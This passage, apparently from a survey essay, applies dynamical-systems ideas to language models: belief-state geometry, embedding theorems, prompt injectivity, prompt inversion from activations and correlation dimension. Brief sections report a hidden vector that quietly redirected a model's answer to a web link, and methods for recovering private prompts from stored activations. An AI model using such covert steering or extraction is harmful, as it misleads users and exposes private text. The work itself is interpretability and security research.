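This theory grew out of attractor reconstruction. Gershenfeld, in *Finding Hidden Meaning*, points out that in 1980 Packard, Crutchfield, Farmer and Shaw had only conjectured that different sets of measurements would give equivalent pictures of an attractor. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, recalls that the next step was to recover the equations of motion. By 1987 he had a method that worked if the researcher happened to choose a suitable type of equation. Otherwise it failed, and the researcher couldn't tell from the failure what to try instead.

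His answer, published in 1989, was to define states by what they predict. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}').$$

For a fair coin, all pasts belong to one causal state, because no history helps to predict the next toss. A delay vector of ten tosses still has 1,024 possible values. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that causal states are the smallest set of states that predicts as well as the full past, and that this set is unique. The field that studies causal states is also called computational mechanics.

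Causal states depend only on the record, while belief states also depend on a choice of hidden states. If the hidden Markov model has no redundant states, different beliefs give different probabilities for future tokens, and each belief that can occur corresponds to one causal state. This is easy to check in Mess3, because the probability that the next token is A equals $0.114 + 0.659\,p_A$, where $p_A$ is the current probability of state A.

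### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, vectors of width 64 and a window of ten tokens. They then ran every possible input through it, computed the exact belief for each one and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the belief:

$$\eta \approx W h + c.$$

The map produced a picture very close to the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the regression does not produce the fractal merely because the target beliefs form one.

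However, Mess3 can't show that the model represents more than its next-token prediction. The formula above converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so any network that predicts this source well must contain the information in the belief. The linear encoding is a little more surprising, because a transformer's last step needs the logarithms of the probabilities, which are not linear in the belief.

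In the second source, Random–Random–XOR, different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. The source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has just seen the first bit. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be either, so the next-token probabilities are identical. But the third bit will equal the second if the first was 0, and be its opposite if the first was 1. A model that merged these two belief states would therefore predict the third bit badly.

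This source has 36 possible beliefs, which Shai and colleagues could recover from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the model's representations, while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%.

That result is good evidence that the model distinguishes pasts with the same next-token probabilities. The evidence about geometry is weaker, because a linear map from a space of 35 or more dimensions can generally send 36 separate points to any 36 targets, and four layers of width 64 provide at least 256 dimensions. If Shai and colleagues measured distances after the regression, as their description suggests, they were also measuring representations already fitted to the beliefs. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to do Bayesian updates.

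### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas attention handles all the tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer gets around this. They proposed that attention adds up a separate correction for each token. For Mess3 the sum is

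$$\hat\eta = \pi + \sum_{n \ge 0} \zeta^{\,n}\,\big(b_{(n)} - \pi\big), \qquad \zeta = 1 - 3x,$$

where $\pi$ is the starting belief, $b_{(n)}$ is the belief that the token $n$ places back would justify by itself, and $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state. The factor $\zeta^n$ appears because old evidence fades as the source moves around.

For A followed by B with the numbers used earlier, $\zeta$ is 0.85 and the sum gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The sum's last entry is negative, so it isn't a valid probability. The sum treats each token's evidence separately, which works badly when single tokens are strong evidence. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the sum closely matched the vectors after attention when the source emitted its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the match got gradually worse outside that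 range. The MLP then transforms the result into something close to the correct fractal.

In the trained models, the attention weights fell off roughly as $\zeta^n$ and hardly depended on which tokens appeared. Attention with nearly constant weights is close to a filtered delay vector. If the weights were exactly proportional to $\zeta^n$ with $\zeta = 0.85$, the attention-weighted sum would be different for every sequence of a given length, so in principle the MLP would receive the whole history. For this small model, then, the two theories describe successive stages of one computation, in which attention compresses the history and the MLP turns the result into a belief.

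The limit on signs that affected the single-head spring model also applies here. If $x$ is above one third, $\zeta$ is negative and the corrections have to alternate in sign, which a single head can't produce. In these cases, single-head models learned a distorted version of the beliefs, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

### Certainty as a limiting case

The two theories make different assumptions and different predictions about what a network should contain.

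| | Delay embedding | Belief states |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The source is deterministic, or the observer knows its random inputs | The source may be random |
| Observations | Numbers that vary smoothly with the state | Tokens from a finite vocabulary |
| What the history identifies | One state | A probability for every state |
| How to recover it from the vector | A smooth function, possibly very complicated | A linear map, in the networks tested so far |
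| Dimension | More than $2D$ coordinates for an attractor of dimension $D$ | At most $n - 1$ for $n$ hidden states |

Linear recovery is natural because the probability of any continuation is a linear function of the belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses this fact to justify linear probes. Trained networks have been observed to represent beliefs linearly, but no theorem says they must. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the Random–Random–XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

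Delay embedding is the special case in which the belief becomes certain. An observer of the pendulum can start with a belief spread over all its states and rule out those that conflict with each new reading. If the delay map is one-to-one, only one state is left after enough noise-free readings, and the delay vector then labels the belief that gives this state all the probability. Similarly, if Mess3 always emitted the letter of its current state, an observer's beliefs would jump between the corners of the triangle, and the fractal would shrink to three points. With Mess3's actual probabilities, even an endless run of A's leaves the probability of state A at 0.989.

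An observer can remain uncertain about the state of a deterministic source. With the doubling map, the observer's belief about the present state never sharpens, however many tokens arrive. Certainty requires that the observations so far determine the present state, as they do under the assumptions of the embedding theorems.

The predicted dimensions also differ in this limit. If we divide the pendulum's loop of states into 100 cells and treat each as a hidden state, beliefs need up to 99 dimensions, and finer cells need more, although the loop itself is one-dimensional. A network could use much less space by storing the position on the loop as a point on a curve. There is some evidence that language models do this for continuous quantities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, 2026) reports curved surfaces in language models' representations of beliefs and concludes that a purely linear description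 is often inadequate.

### Small sources, known in advance

The main objection to this line of work is that the sources are tiny and the researchers already know their structure. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and computed every belief exactly, which nobody can do for English. They note that a hidden Markov model can generate any set of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states, so describing text as the output of such a model doesn't rule anything out. For a realistic source, the beliefs would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has.

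A follow-up by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations*, offers an answer to the problem of size. If a source consists of independent parts, a model can keep a separate belief about each. The researchers combined five small sources into one with 432 tokens. A joint belief needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations, even in networks wide enough for the joint belief. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs inaccurate, the networks still learned a roughly ten-dimensional representation first and expanded it later.

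The output layer may explain part of this. When the parts are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of one term per part, and for these five sources the sums vary in at most 12 dimensions. A model that represented only its next prediction would therefore look similar. The result shows that separate beliefs can save space, but not whether the hidden causes of text divide into independent parts.

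A second problem is that a linear map may recover beliefs that a network never learned to compute. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state sources and compared them with untrained copies and with a list of the last four tokens. The table gives the average error of the recovered beliefs, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

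| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and the bare token list did best every time. An untrained transformer already mixes recent tokens into its vectors, and recent tokens largely determine the belief state in these sources. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where even random features allow accurate linear probes if there are enough of them.

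These experiments don't overturn the earlier ones, in which the fractal became clearer during training. Abdullah X also stopped training once a model came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss. When tokens barely reveal the state, a model could probably meet that standard while ignoring the context. In the middle case, other tests favoured the trained model. Grouping its activations into four clusters recovered the source's transition probabilities better than grouping the untrained model's did, and swapping in activations from a different cluster changed the predictions more than swapping in activations from the same cluster.

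### Pretrained models and natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Without further training, they gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov sources, most of them designed for the study. The models had to work out both the source and its current state. *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025), from the research group behind much of this work, describes the same two-part task for models trained on a mixture of sources.

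Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the probes were more accurate than was possible from the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms. But Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted the next token only about as well as a table based on the last three to five tokens.

In one control especially relevant to delay embedding, the researchers fed the models random letters, each independent of the ones before it. They then measured how well probes could recover from the activations the belief that an observer of the original source would have formed from the last few letters. For three of the four families, the probes still did surprisingly well. Part of the high $R^2$ therefore comes from a general record of recent tokens, which is much like a delay vector. Letters from the original source gave higher scores in most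 cases, and the gap tracked the theoretical prediction.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs in the last third of the layers. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief with the values for a different one, and the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Every belief includes next-token probabilities, so those alone could explain the shift. The researchers also altered the rest of the belief and detected the change in later layers, but they did not show that it affected later predictions.

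In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in readable prose, which is closer to ordinary text than letters from an artificial source are. As Gemma-2-2B wrote each token, Jerpelea pushed its residual stream along one of eight directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. The exact belief about the direction could therefore be computed at every token. A smaller transformer, trained only on this text, represented that belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A probe of this transformer identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact calculation.

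A second small model was trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random. Its $R^2$ on the same test documents was 0.41, so most of the first model's $R^2$ came from recognising the current direction and only about 0.08 from knowing how directions follow one another. The difference between the models disappeared on tokens before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring can't help.

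In both studies, the researchers chose the hidden variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) instead searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like triangles and tetrahedra in ordinary web text, without knowing what they might represent. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, and found 13 candidate groups of features. Five of them passed at least one of two tests of whether position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either.

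This is a fairly weak test, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a single feature is only one. Only one of the five groups also gave a positive result when Levinson pushed the model towards different corners. That group seemed to track grammatical person, but one of its three corners had no recognisable meaning. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and there was no exact belief to compare them with because the process that generated the text is unknown.

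## Which guarantees have been proved for language models themselves?

Anyone with the weights of a language model knows its state and update rule exactly, whereas nobody can write down the state of whatever produces text. Three theorems therefore treat the model itself as the system and describe what an observer can recover about its context window, its token vectors or its prompt. Only the theorem about prompts uses facts about transformers, and it uses very few.

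### A window that overwrites itself

Liu and colleagues write a language model as a window of $c$ tokens that slides along the text. At each step the oldest token drops out, the others move up one place, and the model fills the gap:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i+1}(t) \;\text{ for } i<c, \qquad x_c(t+1) = \pi(y(t)), \qquad y(t) = \phi(x(t)).$$

The network $\phi$ turns the window into a list of scores $y$, and the rule $\pi$ uses the scores to pick a token. By the theorem, an observer who records the scores but never sees the prompt knows the last $t$ tokens in the window after $t$ steps, and the whole window after $c$ steps.

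The proof takes a few lines. The newest token in the window is $\pi(y(t-1))$, the one before it is $\pi(y(t-2))$, and so on. After $c$ steps the model has replaced the entire prompt with its own output, so the observer has a complete copy of the window.

This argument holds for any $\phi$, including a lookup table or a program that prints "the" at every step. With that program, the observer eventually knows that the window contains only "the", but can never find out what the prompt was. Control engineers call a system *reconstructible* if the record determines its present state. Observability is stronger because it requires the record to determine the starting state. Takens could ignore the difference because his update rule is invertible, but a sliding window's update rule is not, since it discards old tokens.

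The last $c$ tokens form a delay vector that is identical to the state, so there is no need to reconstruct the state from partial observations, which is the problem Takens' theorem addresses. The theorem assumes that $\pi$ is deterministic, but this assumption is unnecessary when the observer records the tokens themselves.

The guarantee fails for most commercial chatbots because the company keeps hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the conversation. Liu and colleagues represent these instructions as an extra slot that the sliding never overwrites. The record then covers every other slot, and whether it reveals the hidden text depends on the network.

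A well-chosen input can make it much easier to tell hidden tokens apart. The researchers searched for the input that made GPT-2's outputs differ most across 1,000 possible hidden tokens. With the best input they found, the largest group of hidden tokens that produced identical output shrank to about 1% of the total. But they allowed the input to be any vector, so it need not correspond to text that a user could type.

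A long record can also mislead. For LLaMA-2-7B, the same team constructed a hidden vector that left the answer to "Are large language models dangerous?" unchanged for a full sentence. The model then directed the reader to a web link, whereas the ordinary version went on to explain what language models are for. An observer can stop watching a linear system after a short record, but no comparably short record is enough for a language model.

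### A Takens-type theorem for responses

The closest analogue of Takens' theorem comes from Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*. Their aim is to learn how a model's token vectors are arranged without seeing them, by prompting the model with one token at a time and measuring its responses. The theorem uses the following quantities:

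- $X$ is the space that contains the token vectors, and $\dim X$ is the number of entries in each vector.
- $Z$ is a smooth surface inside $X$ that contains all the token vectors, and $d$ is its dimension.
- $n$ is the number of places in the window. The first $n-1$ always hold the same vectors, and the last holds the vector $x$ under study.
- $f$ is the model, a smooth map that takes $n$ vectors to the next one.
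- $g$ is the measurement, a smooth map that gives $\ell$ numbers for each vector the model produces.
- $m$ is the number of response vectors measured.

The model's first response is $p_1 = f(x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}, x)$. The window then slides, so the second is $p_2 = f(x_2, \ldots, x_{n-1}, x, p_1)$, and so on. Stacking the measurements gives $(g(p_1), \ldots, g(p_m))$. If

$$2d \;<\; m\cdot\min(\ell, \dim X) \;\le\; n\cdot\min(\ell, \dim X),$$

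then for generic $g$, and for $f$ generic given that $g$, this stack is a one-to-one smooth function of $x$ on $Z$, and every small change in $x$ changes it to first order. If $Z$ is also compact, the function is an embedding.

The left-hand inequality is Whitney's count again, with $m$ responses supplying $\ell$ numbers each. The minimum is needed because a vector with $\dim X$ entries contains at most $\dim X$ independent numbers. The right-hand inequality means that $m \le n$, so the measured response can't be longer than the window.

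The proof uses *transversality*, the general theory that explains why two curves in three-dimensional space typically don't intersect. Robinson and colleagues first suppose that the observer sees each response vector in full, and argue that three successive vectors generically separate all values of $x$. They then restrict the observer to $\ell$ numbers per vector and count dimensions to show that the values remain separated.

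Contrary to the proof, the inequality doesn't force $m$ to be at least 3. With $d = 28$ and $\dim X = 4{,}096$, a single response with thousands of measured probabilities satisfies it easily. One of the paper's three experiments has this form, so the proof as written doesn't cover it.

### The case of Llemma-7B

Robinson and colleagues tested the method on Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics with a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, token vectors of 4,096 entries and a context window of 4,096 tokens. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had estimated that the token vectors lie on pieces of dimension 14 or less. They doubled 14 to get a surface of dimension $d = 28$ that should contain all the pieces, so $2d = 56$.

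In the main experiment, they prompted the model with each token many times and estimated the three highest probabilities at each of 30 response positions, ignoring which words these belonged to. With $m = 30$ and $\ell = 3$, this gives $30 \times 3 = 90$ numbers per token, which is well above 56 and below the upper limit of $4{,}096 \times 3 = 12{,}288$. Collecting the data for all 32,016 tokens took 13 hours on a laptop.

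The theorem guarantees coordinates that preserve the arrangement of the token vectors up to continuous deformation. Checking this directly is extremely hard, so Robinson and colleagues compared only the *local dimension* around each token, which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius (doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times in a solid). They report that the dimensions estimated from responses agree closely with those of the token vectors at larger radii, typically between 5 and 10.

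The agreement doesn't extend to small radii, where the actual token vectors have a much higher dimension. Robinson and colleagues regard this fine structure as mostly noise with little effect on the responses. But an embedding would preserve it, and a dimension well above 14 is hard to reconcile with the assumption that $d = 28$. The method also overestimated the dimension around isolated tokens, pulling it towards the overall median of about 10. The neighbour overlap that Ostrow and colleagues used for the Lorenz system would be a more direct test, because it would show whether tokens with similar vectors also have similar responses.

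The results suggest that the large-scale arrangement of token vectors influences what the model writes. They support the theorem less strongly, because Llemma-7B doesn't meet its assumptions.

**Feedback.** In the theorem, the model's output vector goes straight back into the window. In Llemma-7B, the software samples a token, and that token's vector goes back instead. The measured probabilities are averages over the samples. At the second position, for instance, the probability of token $v$ is

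$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, w),$$

where $w$ is the first sampled token. This does vary smoothly with $x$, so sampling need not rule out an embedding theorem of some kind. But this theorem covers repeated application of one deterministic map, and the average doesn't have that form.

The theorem holds for generic maps among *all* smooth maps from $X^n$ to $X$. Transformers of a given design are a very small subset of these maps, described by finitely many weights, and all of them could be exceptions. "Generic" is also weaker here than in Takens' theorem, because the good maps form an intersection of countably many open and dense sets, which can have probability zero. For example, open intervals around every fraction between 0 and 1 form an open and dense set whose total length can be as small as we like, so the intersection of countably many such sets can have length zero.

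The 32,016 token vectors are separate points, and nothing in the model determines which surface they lie on. A smooth closed curve can pass through all of them. If we take that curve as $Z$, the dimension $d$ is 1, and three numbers per token satisfy the inequality, for example one probability from each of three responses. The figure of 28 describes how crowded the vectors look at certain scales, and it may be a sensible summary. But the guarantee concerns a continuous surface, and the model receives only separate points on it.

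### Different prompts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) works with the finite set of possible prompts. It proves that two different prompts almost surely (with probability one over the random weights at the start of training) produce different vectors at the last token in the final layer.

The first step is to show that the last-token vector is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Matrix products, exponentials, softmax, the usual rescaling steps and the nonlinear functions in the MLPs of most current models are all analytic, and composing analytic functions gives another analytic function.

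Next, take two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and let

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the last-token vector and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve on a sheet of paper. One choice of weights with $D > 0$ is therefore enough to show that nearly all choices separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers and let the token and position vectors tell them apart. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the bad weights for all the pairs together still have measure zero.

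Finally, training must not move the weights onto the bad set. A training step could do this by squashing a whole region of weights onto a thin set. For example, with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\theta^2/2$, a gradient step of size 1 sends every value of $\theta$ to zero. A step of size 0.1 multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, which leaves the possible values spread out. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for a transformer and step sizes between 0 and 1, squashing can happen only on a set of measure zero. The weights therefore avoid the bad set with probability one after any finite number of steps.

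The proof only requires vectors with at least four entries, whatever the size of the vocabulary or the length of the prompts. In a toy model, even one entry can be enough to distinguish every prompt. Let token A have the value $a$ and token B the value $b$, and summarise a two-token prompt by $w$ times the first value plus the second. The four possible prompts give $wa+a$, $wa+b$, $wb+a$ and $wb+b$. Two of these coincide only if $a = b$ or if $w$ is 0, 1 or −1, and randomly chosen numbers avoid all these cases. The embedding theorems give the same result, since a finite set has dimension zero and one coordinate is therefore enough.

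The result holds for an untrained network and still holds after training, so it has little to do with what the model has learned.

How a model encodes position matters more than its width. The proof adds a separate position vector to each token vector, as GPT-2 does. Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys, so position affects only the attention weights. If a prompt is one token repeated, every attention head averages identical vectors, and the result is the same whatever the attention weights are. One copy of the token and ten copies therefore give the same last-token vector for every choice of $\theta$. Llama 3.1 avoids this collision by placing a special start token before the text. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) allows for such cases by proving that, for each layer, either nearly all choices of $\theta$ separate all the prompts or none do.

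### How close can two vectors be?

The theorem rules out exact collisions but gives no minimum distance. In the example with the loss $\theta^2/2$, the weight never reaches zero, but 200 steps of size 0.1 shrink it by a factor of more than a billion. The representations of two prompts could similarly remain distinct but be too close to tell apart in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances between last-token vectors in twelve models from six families. They used 100,000 passages of web text, encyclopaedia articles and computer code, and compared all five billion pairs. Every distance was far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. (A second table gives 1.274 for the final layer, which is the figure for Mistral-7B in the first table.) The closest pairs they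 inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, usually differing only in blank lines at the end.

They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every possible next token to each. For Gemma-3 1B this gave 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These tests show that ordinary prompts are well separated, but they can't show much about other prompts, because about $10^{4814}$ different prompts would fill GPT-2's context window.

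A counting argument shows that some of those prompts must be close together. If $N$ vectors of width $d$ all have length at most $R$, the smallest distance $\delta$ between them satisfies

$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{2R}{N^{1/d} - 1}.$$

GPT-2 small has $d = 768$, so at least two full windows have vectors within about a millionth of $R$ of each other. Width matters here because vectors can be farther apart in a wider model.

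When numbers are rounded, some sufficiently long prompts must share exactly the same vector. A last-token vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, which take up 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits each. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times that long. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so the count doesn't imply that two sensible documents will ever share a vector.

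Coarser rounding, called *quantisation*, reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. Rounding the weights has quite different effects from rounding the activations. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances increased. The activations in such a model can still take very many values. However, the theorem no longer applies to the model, because its weights lie on a finite grid, which has measure zero.

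Von Strauss rounded the activations instead. If the two closest vectors are a distance $\mu$ apart, no two can collide as long as each moves by less than $\mu/2$. Rounding 4,096 entries to multiples of a step $q$ moves a vector by at most $32q$, so collisions are impossible when $q < \mu/64$. On samples from 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. In this deliberately crude method, one unusually large activation set the step size for a whole layer, which may have made the steps too coarse for most entries.

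He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour. For 99% of prompts, this distance was at least about a fifth of the average vector length. This fraction did not change systematically during training, which fits the view that separation comes from the architecture and the random starting weights.

The theorem doesn't cover actual training either. Von Strauss points out that clipping large gradients and computing in low precision both break the theorem's assumptions, and on a computer the set of possible weights is finite in any case. The proof describes an idealised version of these models, and the measured distances are better evidence about the models in use.

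### Recovering the text

If each vector belongs to only one prompt, it should be possible to work backwards. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at *every* position in one layer:

1. Try candidate tokens in the first position until the model produces the recorded first vector.
2. Keep that token, and try candidates in the second position until the second vector matches.
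3. Continue in this way to the end of the prompt.

This works because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Recovering a 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts. The algorithm also uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of this length exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying the tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it made no errors and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

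We can learn less about the last-token theorem from these results than the paper's title suggests. At each step, the candidates differ only in the newest token, whose vector goes directly into the residual stream that the algorithm has to match. That is probably the easiest difference to detect. The theorem guarantees that only one prompt matches a given final vector, but it provides no efficient way to find that prompt from the final vector alone, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave that problem open.

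The search method matters even when every position is available. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski tested a slower method than SIPIT on 10-token prompts in GPT-2 small. For each position, they adjusted an artificial token vector until the model's output matched the recorded one, then looked for a real token nearby. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They credit the wider choice of candidates for the improvement, but the number of steps also doubled. Ten thousand candidates is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the method was by then close to trying every token. SIPIT recovered all of the first 100 prompts in the same test set and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 30 for the slower method.

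Most of the slower method's failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that the vectors of common words lie close together, so a small error leads to the wrong one. Names, numbers and technical terms were easier to recover, so stored activations may not conceal private details.

When the method chose a wrong token, the model's output clearly did not match the recorded vectors, so the failures were not collisions. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. An attacker can therefore tell whether the recovered text is right without seeing the original.

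### One-to-one does not mean readable

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their theorem gives interpretability research a sound foundation, because a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. This claim is true of the literal text, but it is weak when applied to anything a researcher might want to find.

Suppose that a prompt asks for the prime factors of 8,051. The last-token vector determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the answer, 83 and 97. In this sense the vector contains the factors, even if the network's weights are random. That does not show that the network has computed them. A good cipher, like the map from prompts to vectors, is one-to-one, but its output is designed to be unreadable without the key.

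An embedding of a continuous set guarantees that nearby states have nearby delay vectors and that the readings vary smoothly with the state. A one-to-one map on a finite set of prompts doesn't guarantee this and could scatter similar prompts at random. Trained models evidently don't scatter them, since linear probes work as well as they do, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Being one-to-one can even make a model harder to interpret. All 1,024 records of ten fair coin tosses belong to one causal state, but a transformer almost surely gives them 1,024 different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues found something similar in real models when they put 10,000 different passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The most likely next word was always "dog", but in Llama 3.1 8B no two of the final vectors were closer than 6.2. To learn what a model has inferred, a researcher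 needs to know which of these differences affect its later output and which are just left over from the text.

The table compares the results by what they offer such a researcher.

| Result | What an observer can recover | From what | For which models | Use in interpreting a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window theorem, Liu and colleagues | The current window, once the model has overwritten it | The last $c$ outputs | Any deterministic rule that fills a window with its own output | Shows that only hidden text leaves anything to reconstruct |
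| Takens-type theorem, Robinson and colleagues | The arrangement of token vectors, up to continuous deformation | At least $2d+1$ measurements of the responses to each token | Generic smooth maps with continuous feedback, which may not include any transformer | Suggests a way to estimate the dimension of a closed model's token vectors |
| Last-token theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues | The prompt, in principle | The final vector at the last token | Transformers with analytic parts, random starting weights and exact arithmetic | Rules out lost text as the reason for a failed probe |
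| SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues | The prompt, in practice | The vectors at every position in one layer, and the weights | GPT-2 small, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in tests on short prompts | Turns stored activations back into text, without explaining them |

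## Can fractal dimension, Lyapunov exponents and attractors be measured in a language model?

Standard software will compute fractal dimensions and Lyapunov exponents for almost any series of vectors, whether or not the series comes from an attractor, so the hard part is interpreting the results.

The usual estimate of an attractor's dimension is the *correlation dimension*. Take $N$ points on a trajectory, and let $C(r)$ be the fraction of pairs that lie closer together than $r$. If

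$$C(r) \propto r^{D}$$

for small $r$, then $D$ is the correlation dimension. On the pendulum's loop of states, doubling a small $r$ doubles the number of neighbours, so $D = 1$. In practice, researchers plot $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ and measure the slope of the straightest part. The definition concerns the limit as $r$ goes to zero, where a finite record has no pairs left. *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, therefore describes the problem as "inherently ill-posed".

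The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If you can run the system, you can start a slightly displaced copy, record how far it moves away in one step, pull it back to the original distance and repeat. The average logarithm of the growth factor estimates $\lambda$. With only a recorded series, you have to find similar delay vectors and measure how quickly they separate, which takes far more data. Working from a series can also produce exponents that the system doesn't have. *Spurious Lyapunov Exponents Computed Using the Eckmann-Ruelle Procedure* applies a standard method to the logistic map after placing it in three dimensions, and gets three exponents, although the map has one variable and therefore only one exponent.

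### A dimension of about 6.5 for philosophy articles

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured the dimension of text as a language model processes it. At each position, they recorded a vector of the log-probabilities the model assigned to every token in its vocabulary. They computed the correlation dimension of these vectors over the first 20,000 tokens of 60 long articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

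The model generates no text in this experiment. If there is a hidden state, it belongs to the source of the article, whose update rule nobody knows, and the model acts as a complicated observation function of that state.

Across well-trained models, the average dimension was close to 6.5. It was about 5 for source code in C, Java and Python, and above 10 for text with its words shuffled. Individual articles ranged from 3.1 to 9.3. The articles' values from two Qwen2.5 models were strongly correlated (0.90), but the correlation between the larger of these and Falcon3-10B was weaker (0.63), so the dimension depends partly on the model used to measure it. It was not correlated with how hard the articles were to predict.

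Du and Tanaka-Ishii also limited how much preceding text the models could use. The estimated dimension rose from about 3 with the shortest contexts to about 8 with 32 tokens, then fell back towards 6.5. The starting value is low partly because, with one token of context, every occurrence of a word gives exactly the same vector. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that the dimension later falls because longer contexts let the model treat some of the variation as redundant. The extra tokens pass through a trained model instead of becoming extra coordinates, so the dimension need not behave as it does with a delay vector, where adding readings should raise the estimate until it levels off at the attractor's dimension.

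### Does one prediction contain the state?

A vector of next-token probabilities might miss part of the state, so Du and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the measurement on stacks of three and five successive vectors. The curves of $\log C(r)$ shifted to the right, but their slopes at small distances hardly changed. They conclude that next-token probabilities are enough to characterise the dimension of the model's evolution.

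The test rules out independence between successive vectors, since stacking three independent vectors would triple the dimension. It doesn't show that one vector contains the state, because distinct states can merge into the same vector without changing the dimension. Single readings of the pendulum's angle fill an interval, and pairs of readings form a loop. Both have dimension 1, although a single reading can't distinguish a rising pendulum from a falling one.

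Nor does it require a deterministic source. Suppose that the next vector depends smoothly on the current one and on which token appears:

$$x_{t+1} = U(x_t, w_t).$$

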